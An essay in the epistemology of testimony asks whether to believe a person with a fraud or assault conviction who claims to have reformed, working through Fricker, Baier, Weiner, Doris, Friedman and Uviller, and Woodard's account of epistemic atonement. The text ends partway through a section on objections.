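# Trusting the word of an agent who has done serious harm and claims to have reformed

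## Testimony, trust and what makes a speaker credible

Whether to believe someone who has done serious harm and claims to have reformed is a problem in the epistemology of testimony, which studies when people are justified in believing what others tell them. Courts face this problem when a witness has criminal convictions, and employers and families face it without rules of evidence to guide them. The problem is also ethical, since a hearer who wrongly refuses to believe a speaker may do the speaker an injustice.

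In a hypothetical case, Dana ran a fraud some years ago that ruined hundreds of people. She has served her sentence and says she has changed. When a friend is about to move his savings into a pension scheme, she tells him it is fraudulent, and he has to decide whether to believe her. Many people will feel that her crime counts more heavily against her word than a violent assault would, because fraud consists of lies. However, her experience of fraud also makes her a natural person to ask about a suspicious pension scheme.

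### Testimony and advice

Dana's warning is testimony in the broad philosophical sense of a statement that a speaker offers to others as true, whether in court or in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady proposed a narrower definition in 1992, under which a statement is testimony only if it is evidence for what the speaker states and she has the competence or credentials to state it truly. Critics reply that a speaker still testifies on a topic even if everyone knows she is unreliable about it and her testimony is worthless. The broad definition is much more convenient for a case like Dana's, because under Coady's nobody could say whether she had testified until they had settled the disputed question of whether she was credible.

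If Dana goes on to tell her friend to keep his money out of the scheme, she is giving advice, a statement about what the hearer should do. Some philosophers treat advice as just another assertion, on a matter relevant to the hearer's decision, but Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, argues that adviser and advisee think through a practical question jointly. Either way, advice can come with reasons the hearer can check. Dana might point out that the scheme promises the same return every year and that no independent firm holds the assets. Her friend can look into both points, and the more he finds out, the less he has to rely on Dana's word.

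He can also follow the advice without believing the testimony, because even a modest chance of losing his pension may be reason enough to put the money elsewhere. But advice gives a dishonest speaker another way to exploit a listener. Dana could be telling the truth about this scheme to steer him into another that pays her a commission.

### Competence and sincerity

A speaker's word can fail because she does not believe what she says, or because what she believes is false. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, built a definition of trustworthiness from these two possibilities. Suppose a speaker asserts P on some occasion. She is trustworthy in that assertion if and only if she meets both of these conditions:

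- Sincerity: she believes what she is asserting.
- Competence: if she were to assert P sincerely on that occasion, P would be true.

Since she did assert P, it follows that P. Because the definition applies to one utterance at a time, Fricker concludes that a person who is untrustworthy in general can still be trustworthy in a particular thing she says, and that a hearer can sometimes know this. So the friend needs to know only whether Dana is trustworthy in her one statement about the pension scheme. He does not have to reach a verdict on her character, though it may be part of his evidence.

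Either condition can fail while the other holds. An honest uncle who cannot read a balance sheet is sincere but incompetent when he talks about pension schemes. Dana the fraudster is close to the opposite. Her conviction bears on her sincerity because it is evidence that she lied for money to people who were relying on her. It is no evidence against her competence and may be evidence for it, since someone who has built a sham investment presumably knows how one works. The assault conviction does not bear directly on either condition. It could matter indirectly if it reflected a more general fault, such as indifference to other people, but someone would have to show that this fault also makes people lie.

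Fricker sets a lower bar for presuming sincerity than for presuming competence. In her view, a hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere as long as the hearer stays alert for signs of duplicity and notices none. The hearer may presume competence this readily only about everyday matters on which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. The soundness of a pension scheme is not such a matter, so if a stranger volunteered Dana's warning, the hearer could presume that the stranger was sincere but not that the stranger was competent. If Dana committed fraud, her conviction removes the presumption of sincerity but gives her friend some reason to think she knows what she is talking about. If she committed assault, she is probably in the stranger's position on both counts.

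Fricker thinks a hearer can judge a speaker's sincerity better by working out why she is making this assertion now than by counting how often she has told the truth before. His view of whether the assertion is true should then follow from that explanation. Dana may be warning her friend because she recognised the design of the scheme, because she has a grudge against the man who runs it, or because she has a rival product to sell. She may also want her friend to see her as reformed, which could lead her to give a true warning or to exaggerate a weak suspicion. Her record makes some of these explanations more likely than they would be for somebody else, but it cannot show which one is correct.

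### Who has to show what

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a hearer needs before he may believe a speaker. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, say that he needs positive reasons to think her testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. He must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If Dana says that money is missing from the pension scheme, evidence that she lies is a defeater, and so is a clean audit of the scheme. Non-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, drop the demand for positive reasons and say that a hearer may believe what people tell him unless he has an undefeated defeater.

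Hume's followers also disagree about what the positive reasons should be about. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker, a local reductionist, asks only whether this speaker is reliable on this occasion, which is the question Dana raises. Fricker's circularity rule is also milder. It requires only that the evidence for a speaker's trustworthiness not depend on that speaker's own testimony. This still rules out using Dana's statement "I have changed" as evidence that Dana is trustworthy.

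A standard objection to reductionism is that small children who believe their parents, and travellers who believe a passer-by's directions, seem justified although they have little or no evidence about the speaker. Critics of non-reductionism commonly object that it seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website merely because he knows nothing to the blogger's discredit. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from the psychology of lie detection that hearers who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do about as well as hearers who trust blindly. Others interpret the evidence differently, but if Michaelian is right, Dana's friend will learn little from watching her face and should focus more on what he knows about her past and her motives.

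Once the friend knows about Dana's past, the dispute between reductionists and non-reductionists matters much less in practice. A reductionist friend needed positive reasons to believe her before he heard of the fraud, and now he needs stronger ones. A non-reductionist friend needed none before, but the fraud gives him a defeater, and he may believe Dana only if something defeats it. Evidence that her dishonesty has ended would do so, and evidence that she has no motive to lie about this scheme might. These are the kind of positive reasons the reductionist wanted from the start, so both friends would look for the same evidence.

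This near agreement holds only if the record is a defeater in the first place. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely cast doubt on the speaker's trustworthiness, and she argues that only strong evidence can defeat a genuine presumptive right to believe. A recent conviction for lying to investors is easily strong enough. A conviction for assault may not be, and then the non-reductionist may go on believing Dana by default, while the reductionist still needs reasons to do so.

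Reductionists and non-reductionists also differ over what follows apparent reform. Suppose that over several years the friend collects just enough evidence that Dana has changed to cancel the force of her fraud conviction. For a non-reductionist, the defeater is then gone and the presumption returns. Dana is entitled to the same trust as any stranger, and anyone who still doubts her needs a new reason. A reductionist will answer that cancelling a reason to disbelieve Dana does not supply a reason to believe her, so her friend still needs support for what she says. Mixed evidence of reform widens the gap. If only strong evidence of untrustworthiness counts as a defeater, a non-reductionist may believe Dana again as soon as the case against her is no longer strong, possibly long before anyone has shown that she has reformed. Fricker would fall somewhere between the two, since she presumes sincerity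 in the absence of warning signs and would require support mostly for competence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out an argument, adapted from Laurence BonJour, that it is inconsistent to let bad evidence count against a speaker without also requiring good evidence in her favour. It also gives a reply that Green drew in 2007 from the law of fraud. Someone who sues for fraud must have been justified in relying on the defendant. He fails this test if he had evidence against what the defendant told him, but not merely because he lacked evidence that the defendant was reliable. So if Dana's victims had sued her, the court would not have required them to show their grounds for believing her. The analogy is some evidence of what people ordinarily count as reasonable, but it is weaker as an argument about justification, because judges may also go easy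 on victims to deter swindlers. It also doesn't help us decide how to treat old evidence against a speaker, which is the kind Dana's friend has.

### Trust and reliance

A person can act on what Dana says, or even believe it, without trusting her. Annette Baier drew this distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She proposed that to trust someone is to depend on her good will, while relying on her may be no more than depending on her habits, fears or interests. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed but would have had no complaint against him. Trust, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers have ignored the category of being let down, but it is useful for testimony. If the friend trusts Dana and she has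 lied, she has betrayed him, but if she was sincere and careless about the facts, it is more accurate to say that she has let him down.

Katherine Hawley argues that commitment, rather than good will, distinguishes trust from mere reliance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague, but has no grievance on a day without leftovers unless the two have come to an understanding about lunch. Her view suits testimony rather well, because a speaker who tells someone that P plausibly commits herself to its being true, whatever she feels about the hearer. Hinchman (2012), following Paul Faulkner, looks at the relation between speaker and hearer in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*: a hearer who trusts a speaker, unlike an eavesdropper, relies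 on her attitude to his reliance on her.

Epistemic trust here means relying on someone as a source of truth on the assumption that they are competent and sincere. The friend can rely on Dana's statement without assuming this. Suppose she tells him that the firm named as the scheme's auditor does not exist. Before he looks it up, he can at least reason that a liar who expects to be checked has less reason to lie. Once he has looked it up, his belief rests on the register, and Dana has only told him where to look. Or suppose she helped design the scheme before her arrest, and exposing it could lead to a second prosecution. Her friend may reason that, with such a strong interest in keeping quiet, she would hardly say such a thing unless it were true. He is then relying on her prudence. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," and describes shoppers who keep buying food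 after a poisoning because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

An overheard remark works in much the same way. If the friend hears Dana telling her sister to get her money out, he has evidence about the scheme even though Dana hasn't asked him to trust her. It may be better evidence than a warning addressed to him, since she was not trying to influence him.

Reliance of this kind has limits, and a fraudster's record makes them tighter. The friend has to be right about where Dana's interests lie, and a person who has deceived hundreds of investors may know how to make a profitable statement look like a sacrifice. Many statements, moreover, are neither easy to check nor costly to make. Dana's claim that she has changed is one of them, at least when she first makes it. There her friend must either find evidence that does not come from her, or trust her, or suspend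 judgement. (People sometimes extend trust partly in order to make the other person more trustworthy, which philosophers call therapeutic trust, but that is a reason for trusting her and no evidence that she is telling the truth.)

It may matter to Dana whether the friend distrusts her or merely does not rely on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people are apt to be hurt or angry when they find that someone distrusts them without good reason, but they need not mind when someone merely does not rely on them. *Trust* also treats distrust as more than the absence of trust, so the friend could check every figure Dana gives him and still not distrust her. He should avoid giving her a credibility deficit, which in the sense used in *Norms of Credibility* (2018) means believing her less than the evidence warrants. To know whether he is doing so, he would have to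 know what the evidence warrants, which depends on how much a conviction for fraud, or for assault, shows about the truth of what a person says years later, and on whether Dana really has changed. If she has, the question remains what her hearers owe her, and whether that includes belief.

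## Whether serious wrongdoing shows a speaker to be untruthful

Many people who distrust Dana because of her crime would not spell out their reasons. If her friend tried to, he might argue as follows:

1. Dana did serious harm.
2. Someone who does serious harm disregards other people.
3. People who disregard others lie more readily than people who do not.
4. So Dana's word is worth less than it would be without her record.

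The argument applies to an assault as much as to a fraud, because it doesn't depend on whether the crime involved lying. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned similarly about witnesses. He wrote that a conviction shows a "general readiness to do evil", from which a jury may infer that the witness is ready to lie in the case before it. The argument also assumes that Dana's disregard for others has lasted. Even if her friend grants that for now, he has reason to doubt some other parts of the argument.

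### From the harm to a disregard for others

The amount of harm someone did is a poor guide to how little they cared about it. Peet's *Testimonial Worth* compares two drunk drivers who speed through a residential neighbourhood. Sam hits and kills a child, while Bam gets home safely because no child runs into the road. Both men acted from the same values and motives. Similarly, a punch that bruises one person may kill another, and Dana's fraud might have ruined ten people instead of hundreds if fewer had invested. Her friend would learn more from finding out what she knew and intended than from adding up the damage.

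If he does look at what she knew, he can fairly safely infer disregard from the fraud. To keep it going, Dana had to repeatedly take savings from people who she knew would lose them. Her fraud is also stronger evidence because most people who handle other people's money do not steal it. Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, points out that conduct is good evidence of a trait only in situations where people's behavior varies. If nearly everyone at a party is talkative, being talkative there is no sign of an outgoing personality.

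An assault is harder to interpret. If Dana beat a stranger for his wallet, she showed about as much disregard for him as the fraudster showed for her investors. If she hit a man who had been threatening her sister, many people might have done the same, and we can infer much less about her from the blow. The word "assault" on a criminal record does not distinguish these cases.

### Lies as evidence about later statements

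If Dana committed fraud, she told lies, and those lies are evidence about her later statements. Her friend's argument therefore doesn't need to appeal to disregard. In *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony*, Weiner (2020) uses this idea to argue that testimony is subject to a norm, and that the penalty for breaking it is a loss of credibility.

Weiner begins with sufficient conditions for the existence of a norm that a sanction enforces. Suppose that:

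- anyone whose act of type A lacks a certain property F ought, as a result, to lose some power P; and
- people who do things of type A usually mean to go on using P.

Then there is a norm that acts of type A should have F, and the loss of P is the sanction for violating it. The condition about future intentions separates sanctions from side effects. A cook who heats milk in a pot can no longer use that pot for kosher meat, but cooks in general don't plan to use their pots for kosher meat, so the loss does not enforce any norm of cooking. Cooks in a kosher restaurant that serves meat do plan to, so the same loss is a sanction for them.

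For testimony, A is the act of testifying, F is truth, and P is the power to make people believe something by telling them. Anyone who intends to keep testifying intends to keep using that power. Weiner still has to show that a false statement makes it appropriate for the speaker to lose some of it. He argues that a false statement reveals a lack of either sincerity or competence, the two qualities Fricker requires of a trustworthy speaker. Insincerity gives hearers reason to doubt whatever the speaker says later. Incompetence gives them reason to doubt her on that topic, but it also shows a lack of what Weiner calls circumspection, the habit of testifying only on topics one knows about, and so gives them some reason to doubt her on other topics too. Hearers who then believe her less are responding correctly to their evidence, and they need not think of themselves as punishing her.

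Weiner leaves open whether the norm requires truth or justification. A speaker who had good evidence for a claim that turned out false may have shown that she is competent, while one who guessed correctly has shown that she is careless. The choice makes no difference in the case of Dana the fraudster, because when she told investors that their money was safe, her claim was false and unjustified, and she did not believe it.

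Because the argument starts from a statement, it does not cover an assault. If Dana lied to the police about the assault or perjured herself at the trial, those lies would count against her later testimony, but the violence would not. Weiner's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they do not rule out other grounds for doubting a violent offender. Weiner compares hearers who disbelieve members of marginalised groups to officials who punish people for breaking laws they have not broken. A friend who trusts Dana's testimony less because of the assault alone, without evidence that such violence is linked to lying, makes a similar mistake for a less ugly reason.

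The loss of credibility rests on evidence, so it should last as long as the old lies remain evidence about new statements. Nobody can fix its length in advance, as a judge does with a prison sentence. It is also unclear how widely the loss should apply. Weiner allows that sincerity may vary with topic and audience, giving the examples of a generally honest man who insists that he doesn't wear a toupee and another who lies to everyone but his mother. If Dana lied to investors and never to her friends, her lies to investors are weaker evidence about what she tells a friend. Psychologists would have to establish how many people are like this.

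### Whether honesty is a general trait

Doris gives the name "globalism" to a view of character that combines three claims:

- Consistency: people who have a trait show it reliably across many different situations, including ones that make it difficult to show.
- Stability: people who have a trait show it reliably when much the same situation recurs.
- Evaluative integration: good traits tend to occur with other good traits, and bad with bad.

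The inferences people draw from Dana's record depend on different parts of this view. Someone who expects her to lie because she was violent relies on evaluative integration, since violence and dishonesty are different vices. Someone who expects her to lie to a friend because she lied to investors relies on consistency. Someone who expects her to cheat investors again if she had the chance needs only stability. Doris accepts a version of stability and rejects the other two claims. If he is right, the fraud is evidence mostly that she might commit further fraud, and the assault is almost no evidence about her truthfulness.

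His case for this draws on a long line of studies. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a very thorough study of honest and deceptive behaviour in schoolchildren. They found that the children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations, which is not what we would expect if a general trait of honesty governed their behaviour. They concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". A year later Theodore Newcomb reported a comparable result for introversion and extraversion among "problem boys". In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued more generally that nobody had demonstrated the consistency that broad personality traits require. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter on the dispute that followed, Mischel thought behaviour was too inconsistent for broad traits to describe well how individuals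 differ.

Situationism, the position Doris builds on this research, allows for "local" traits, such as honesty in one particular kind of situation. Doris thinks these traits can last for years and make one person's conduct differ from another's, but he expects them to be very narrow. Someone may always be helpful in one situation and never in another that looks much like it.

Many psychologists find more regularity in behaviour than this suggests. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, observes that people experience both themselves and others as having some consistency as well as flexibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* discusses situationism alongside later models that keep some role for personality. These include the Big Five model, which describes people by their positions on five broad dimensions, and the CAPS model, which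 describes stable patterns in how a person responds to different types of situation. Psychologists now widely accept that personality and situation both influence behaviour and interact.

Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that honesty in any one situation correlates at 0.2 with honesty in any other. One observation of a child would then be a poor guide to the next. But the average of many observations is much steadier than any one of them. Under standard assumptions, the average over *k* situations correlates with the average over another *k* situations at

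*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between single situations. With *r* at 0.2 and *k* at 20, the result is about 0.83. So a low correlation between single acts is compatible with large and lasting differences in how honest people are overall. It doesn't follow that anyone can predict a single act well. On the same figures, the average of 20 observations correlates with one further act at only about 0.41, and no number of observations could raise that above 0.45. Dana's friend wants to know about a single statement, so he is in the less favourable position.

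A fraud that ran for years contains many lies and so provides a large sample of Dana's behaviour, but nearly all of it comes from one kind of situation, in which she was selling a sham investment. It is therefore much better evidence of what she did in that situation than of what she does elsewhere. An assault conviction typically concerns one event, and Dana's truthfulness may never have been at issue.

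The claim that people who disregard others lie more readily is weaker, because it depends on a connection between different vices. Doris gives the example of the queen who says "Let them eat cake". She lacks compassion, but she is not lying. Peet distinguishes a person's moral character from her character as a testifier, which includes her commitment to truthfulness and her care in forming beliefs. Someone with a bad moral character could still be a good testifier. These examples show that callousness and candour can coexist, but not how often they do, and there is little direct evidence on that. An American court remarked in 1987 that nobody had ever tested whether felons commit perjury more often than other witnesses in a similar position, and that felons might not. A Temple Law commentary likewise notes the lack of proof that character in general predicts who will lie under oath.

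None of this shows that violent offenders are as truthful as everyone else. Hartshorne and May studied schoolchildren, and people who have committed serious crimes may be more consistent in their vices. Even a weak connection between violence and dishonesty would make an assault some evidence against Dana's word. But her friend has no good basis for treating it as more than slight evidence, though he may well be inclined to. Cardiff University's *Legal Character Evidence Prohibitions and the Opacity of Character* concludes that people commonly overestimate the value of character evidence, and gives this as a reason for courts to exclude it.

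### When a motive matters more than a record

In *Character Impeachment Evidence* (1991), the legal scholar Richard Friedman argued that even a bad character reveals little about whether a defendant is lying when he testifies that he is innocent. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. As Uviller (1994), in *Unconvinced, Unreconstructed, and Unrepentant*, sets it out, a juror needs three probabilities:

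- the probability that the defendant is innocent, judged without his testimony;
- the probability that he would testify as he did if he were innocent;
- the probability that he would testify as he did if he were guilty.

Bayes' theorem combines them as follows:

odds of guilt after the testimony = odds of guilt before it × P(testimony if guilty) / P(testimony if innocent).

An innocent defendant who testifies will almost certainly deny the crime, and so will a guilty one, since he wants to avoid punishment. Evidence that the defendant is dishonest could matter only by raising the probability that he would deny the crime if guilty, and that probability is already near its maximum. Friedman adds that a juror who imagines the defendant guilty is already imagining someone who committed the crime on trial, so the juror learns little more about that person from evidence of another crime.

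To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the other evidence leaves guilt and innocence equally likely, and an innocent defendant would deny the crime with probability 0.95. Suppose also that a guilty defendant would deny it with probability 0.90 if he had no previous convictions and 0.95 if he had several. After hearing the denial, the juror should put the probability of guilt at about 49 per cent for the defendant with no convictions and 50 per cent for the one with several.

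For a witness with little at stake, the record can make a larger difference. Suppose a bystander testifies that he saw a blue car drive away from a shooting, and that before he testifies there is a 50 per cent chance that there was such a car. If there was, he would report it with probability 0.90. If there was not, an ordinary witness would invent it with probability 0.02 and a dishonest one with probability 0.10. The chance that the report is false is then about 2 per cent for the ordinary witness and 10 per cent for the dishonest one. *Between Rock and a Hard Place* (Hornstein, 1997) reports that Friedman therefore proposed that courts stop allowing attacks on defendants' credibility through their character but still allow some such attacks on other witnesses.

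Uviller objects that Friedman takes for granted what the jury has to decide. The jurors do not know whether the defendant is guilty, and they want to find out whether this particular man is lying. Uviller argues that a bad record, if it shows anything, shows that the defendant is guilty and therefore lying, not that he would be more likely to lie if he were guilty. In the formula, the record changes the odds of guilt before the testimony, and Friedman's point about the defendant's motive does not change that.

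This is the best reply to Friedman, but it is awkward in court because, as Hornstein explains, the law of evidence generally forbids jurors to reason from a defendant's criminal character to the conclusion that he committed the crime on trial. Uviller has therefore shown that the record is relevant, but through an inference that jurors are mostly not allowed to make. Dana's friend can make it. If someone accused her of a new fraud and she denied it, he could reasonably think that the old fraud made the accusation more likely to be true and her denial more likely to be false, without having any view about how readily she lies.

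Uviller is more sceptical than Friedman that a criminal record shows whether a witness will lie. He thinks people decide whether to lie on the witness stand mainly by considering how much they have at stake and how likely they are to be believed. He writes that past crimes, even crimes of dishonesty such as passing a bad cheque, are like "a candle in a halogen beam" beside these considerations. He bases this on his own reading of human nature, not on a study.

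If Friedman is right about strong motives, a record of dishonesty should matter most when the temptation to lie is moderate. Honest people also lie when they have a strong enough reason, and even a practised fraudster will usually tell the truth when there is no reason to lie, because it is less trouble. They differ when the possible gain would tempt a fraudster but not most other people, such as a modest commission on a rival pension scheme. Dana's statement that she has changed is closer to the defendant's denial, because almost anyone with her record would want people to believe it, whether or not it was true. Her friend would therefore learn little from hearing it, even if he had no particular reason to think her a liar.

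### Rejecting a claim and rejecting an argument

An *ad hominem* argument is directed at the person who makes a claim instead of at the claim, and logicians usually treat such arguments as fallacies. Whether someone who brings up Dana's conviction commits this fallacy depends on what they use it for.

Suppose Dana, a convicted fraudster, argues that the pension scheme has paid one per cent every month for ten years, that no honest fund invested in shares produces such steady returns, and that the scheme is therefore not an honest fund invested in shares. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and its validity doesn't depend on who makes it. Pointing out Dana's conviction is a fallacy if it is meant to show that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it is a fair reply to someone who accepted the ten years of returns only because she said so. Once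 that person reads the figures in the scheme's own accounts, her record no longer gives them a reason to doubt that the scheme reported them.

Weiner draws a related distinction between testimony and other assertions. A person who points out a blackbird in a tree may only want the hearer to look, in which case the hearer gets his own reason to believe the bird is there. Weiner adds that if the bird turns out to be a starling, the hearer may be less inclined to look next time. Similarly, Dana's record may reasonably influence whether her friend spends an evening on the accounts, even though it does not affect what he will find in them.

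Most arguments about practical matters are not logically valid, but offer good reasons that more information could outweigh. Dana might list five suspicious facts about the scheme, all true and easy to confirm, and leave out a sixth that explains them innocently. Even after checking everything she said, her friend would still be relying on her not to have hidden anything. A history of fraud is relevant to that, since much fraud consists of carefully selected true statements. He can reduce the problem by looking for the missing facts himself or by asking the people who run the scheme for their side. A mathematical proof does not raise the same difficulty, because no further fact could make a valid step invalid, but a hearer who cannot follow the proof still has to take its validity on somebody's word.

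### What makes a record more or less relevant

Where the friend does have to take Dana's word, the most important thing to know about her offence is whether it involved deception. The legal name of the crime is only a rough guide to this. An assailant who lured her victim to an empty house with a false story has shown that she lies to get what she wants. Grabbing a bag and running doesn't show that, even though it is theft. Uviller imagines a witness who describes two men fleeing a saloon after a shooting and who was convicted of stealing a car five years earlier. He finds it hard to see how the theft suggests that the description is false. Court rules on prior convictions often single out crimes of dishonesty for similar reasons.

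Dana's present motive may well matter more than her offence. The friend should ask what she would gain if he believed her and the warning were false. Since Dana has lied for money before, a commission from a rival scheme should concern him more than an old quarrel with the man who runs this one. If her offence had instead been an assault during a quarrel, her quarrel with this man might be the greater concern.

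The friend should also compare the situation in which Dana lied with the one she is in now. Both concern investments, but when she ran the fraud she was asking people for money, and now she is advising a friend to keep his. If she went on to recommend a scheme of her own, the situations would be alike in the respect that matters most, and her record would be about as relevant as it could be. Still, the studies of children's honesty found inconsistent behaviour in situations that looked much the same, so the friend could be wrong about which similarities matter to Dana.

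The age of the offence also matters, because a record describes a person during a particular period. Peet notes that someone's character may look good over a long period and poor over a shorter one within it. A fraud that lasted one year out of forty is weaker evidence about Dana's present honesty than a fraud that ended last month, provided that she has behaved honestly since, which the passage of time alone cannot establish. If Dana spent most of the intervening years in prison, where nobody trusted her with their savings, she had little opportunity to repeat the fraud, so her not having done so is only slight evidence that she would not.

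## What it means for an agent to have reformed

Reform is a lasting change in the disposition that produced the harm. A disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, including ones that have not yet arisen, so to say that Dana has reformed is partly to say what she would do if someone handed her his savings again and nobody was checking. Dana committed no fraud while she was in prison, but that is at most desistance, which means that an offender is observed to have stopped offending, whatever the cause.

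To count as reformed, a fraudster need only be about as hard to corrupt as people who have never broken a law. Some offers would corrupt even them, so reform doesn't require her to resist every possible temptation. *Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (Matheson 2024) describes a more thorough change, in which a thief reforms her character until theft is no longer an option for her. Reform comes in degrees, and a hearer can often trust an agent who has changed less than that.

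### What resembles reform

Matheson's thief also feels guilty, apologises and compensates her victim, and he lists these separately from the reform of her character. They often accompany reform, as do several other things that an observer could mistake for it. In each of these cases one of them is present and reform is not:

- Remorse: Dana reads her victims' letters, weeps over them and means it. A year later she is short of money and starts another sham fund, and she feels terrible about that too.
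- Apology: she writes to every investor she ruined, because her lawyer has told her that the parole board will ask about it.
- Compliance under observation: she keeps perfect books for an employer who audits them every week. When he stops, she begins to steal.
- Loss of opportunity: a court bans her from handling other people's money. She would take it if she could get at it.
- Changed incentives: she inherits more than the fraud ever earned her and has no reason to steal. If she lost the inheritance, she would go back to fraud.
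- Changed opinion with unchanged habits of judgement: she used to think that her investors were greedy and deserved to lose their money. She now thinks that fraud is wrong, because a preacher she admires says so, and she will think something else when she admires someone else.

Any of these may help bring about reform. Someone who has had to keep honest books for years may come to prefer doing so. Reform can also occur without most of them, since a person may grow out of a vice and never apologise.

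Changed incentives are the hardest to separate from reform, because almost everyone's honesty depends to some extent on what dishonesty would gain them. The difference is whether the good conduct would continue if the old incentives returned. For some purposes Dana's friend can ignore this difference. If her inheritance is secure, he can rely on her not to steal his wallet, in the sense in which Baier's shoppers rely on the security guards. But he would be unwise to rely on her when lying would get her something that money can't buy, such as his good opinion.

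### Narrow and broad reform

Dana has reformed narrowly if she no longer defrauds investors, and broadly if she no longer deceives people. Her friend wants to know whether her warning about somebody else's pension scheme is honest. Narrow reform doesn't settle that, because she may have given up selling sham investments and still accept a hidden commission for steering people towards real ones. Broad reform would settle it, but he doesn't need that much, because she could tell her hosts that she enjoyed a bad dinner and still be as reliable about pensions. It is enough for him if she no longer deceives people for her own advantage when they rely on what she says about money.

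How broadly an agent must change to count as reformed depends on how broad her fault was. If Doris is right that honesty is mostly specific to particular kinds of situation, Dana's friend can accept a narrower change as reform. But then evidence that Dana has stopped lying to investors is as weak a guide to what she tells her friends as the lies themselves were. Some hearers may treat the fraud as proof that she lies about everything, but treat ten years of honest dealing with clients as evidence only about how she deals with clients. This is inconsistent unless they have a reason to think that dishonesty carries over between situations more than honesty does.

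If Dana's offence was an assault, narrow reform means that she no longer hits people. This matters a great deal to anyone who lives with her, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to believe her about a pension scheme, because the assault did little damage to her credibility in the first place.

### Woodard on changing one's mind

A speaker can also mislead people for years without lying, by sincerely repeating things she has no good reason to believe. Her competence is then at fault, and reform would mean changing how she forms beliefs. In *Epistemic Atonement*, Woodard (2023) asks what such a person still has to do after she has corrected the belief. Woodard uses the term for the process of making up for one's epistemic failures, such as ignoring evidence, holding inconsistent beliefs or looking only for information that supports one side.

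One of Woodard's two main cases is Joe Biden, who for many years supported the Hyde Amendment, which bars the use of US federal funds to pay for most abortions. On 6 June 2019, after intense criticism from fellow Democrats, he came out against it. People who agreed with his new position criticised him anyway. He had explained that circumstances had changed and that women's rights were under attack, and one commentator replied sarcastically that this made those days "so different from all the other days". Woodard argues that if the attack on women's rights was a good reason for Biden to change his mind, it had been a good reason long before June 2019. He never acknowledged having missed it, which left his critics wondering whether he would notice the next such reason. The timing also made it easy to attribute the change to political self-interest, and so to a change in his incentives.

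Woodard admits that politics complicates that example, and her other case is simpler. Marjorie, a friend from a college class, reveals that until six months ago she believed the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. She had ignored a great deal of evidence against this theory because it threatened her worldview. She now believes that al-Qaeda was responsible. Suppose she next mentions MK-Ultra, a project in which the United States tested psychedelic drugs on patients. The project was real, but it sounds like another conspiracy theory, and Woodard expects listeners to be slower to take Marjorie's word for it than that of someone without her history.

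Marjorie's present belief about the attacks is true, but people can arrive at a true belief the same way they arrived at a false one. If she dropped the theory because her new classmates found it embarrassing, she still believes whatever suits her. Woodard compares her to Amir, who forgets to collect a friend from the airport and turns up forty-five minutes late. He eventually does what he promised, but if he doesn't even mention the delay, it would be odd for the friend to go on trusting his promises as before.

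Woodard therefore proposes a trust-restoration account. To atone epistemically, a person must restore epistemic trust and demonstrate that she is trustworthy in what she believes and how she comes to believe it. Woodard means rational trust, which is the trust it would be appropriate for a hearer to have, rather than any trust a speaker can win back through charm. To be trustworthy in this sense, a person must be right most of the time, have good reasons for her beliefs and respond to evidence. She may be trustworthy on some subjects and not on others. Woodard's main argument is that criticising someone's thinking usually involves trusting it less, so making up for bad thinking should involve restoring that trust. Woodard adds that apologies for moral wrongs work in a similar way, and cites experiments in which people who received an apology were more likely to trust the person who had let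 them down.

She describes five strategies, which people can combine:

- Accepting responsibility: Marjorie admits that she ignored the evidence. This shows that she knows which norm she broke, and so is in a better position to keep to it.
- Explaining the mistake: she says how she came to believe the theory and why she stopped. Listeners can then judge whether the cause was a lasting fault or something passing. A logical blunder after a sleepless night is no reason to distrust someone in general.
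- Expressing negative emotion: she is visibly embarrassed. Woodard regards such displays as fairly reliable signs that the person understands what was wrong, and as a defence against the suspicion that the change was merely convenient.
- Committing to improve: she promises to look at a wider range of evidence. If she fails, others can criticise her both for the new mistake and for the broken promise, so the promise raises the price of failing.
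- Epistemic community service: she tries to persuade people who still hold her old belief, as some former believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory have done. Woodard takes the effort as a sign that the change is genuine.

The listed strategies suit Marjorie better than they suit Dana. Nobody suspects Marjorie of lying about her past, so when she explains how she went wrong, a listener can mostly believe her and consider what the explanation reveals about her judgement. Dana's fault was lying, and most of the strategies consist of saying things. In a single afternoon she could accept responsibility, explain herself, look ashamed and promise to do better, without meaning any of it. Community service takes more time and effort, which is a reason to give it more weight.

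### Objections to epistemic atonement

Woodard considers the objection that epistemic atonement isn't really epistemic. If it were, the objector says, people would sometimes have to atone for mistakes they never expressed or acted on. They never have to, so they must be atoning for what they said or did because of the mistake.

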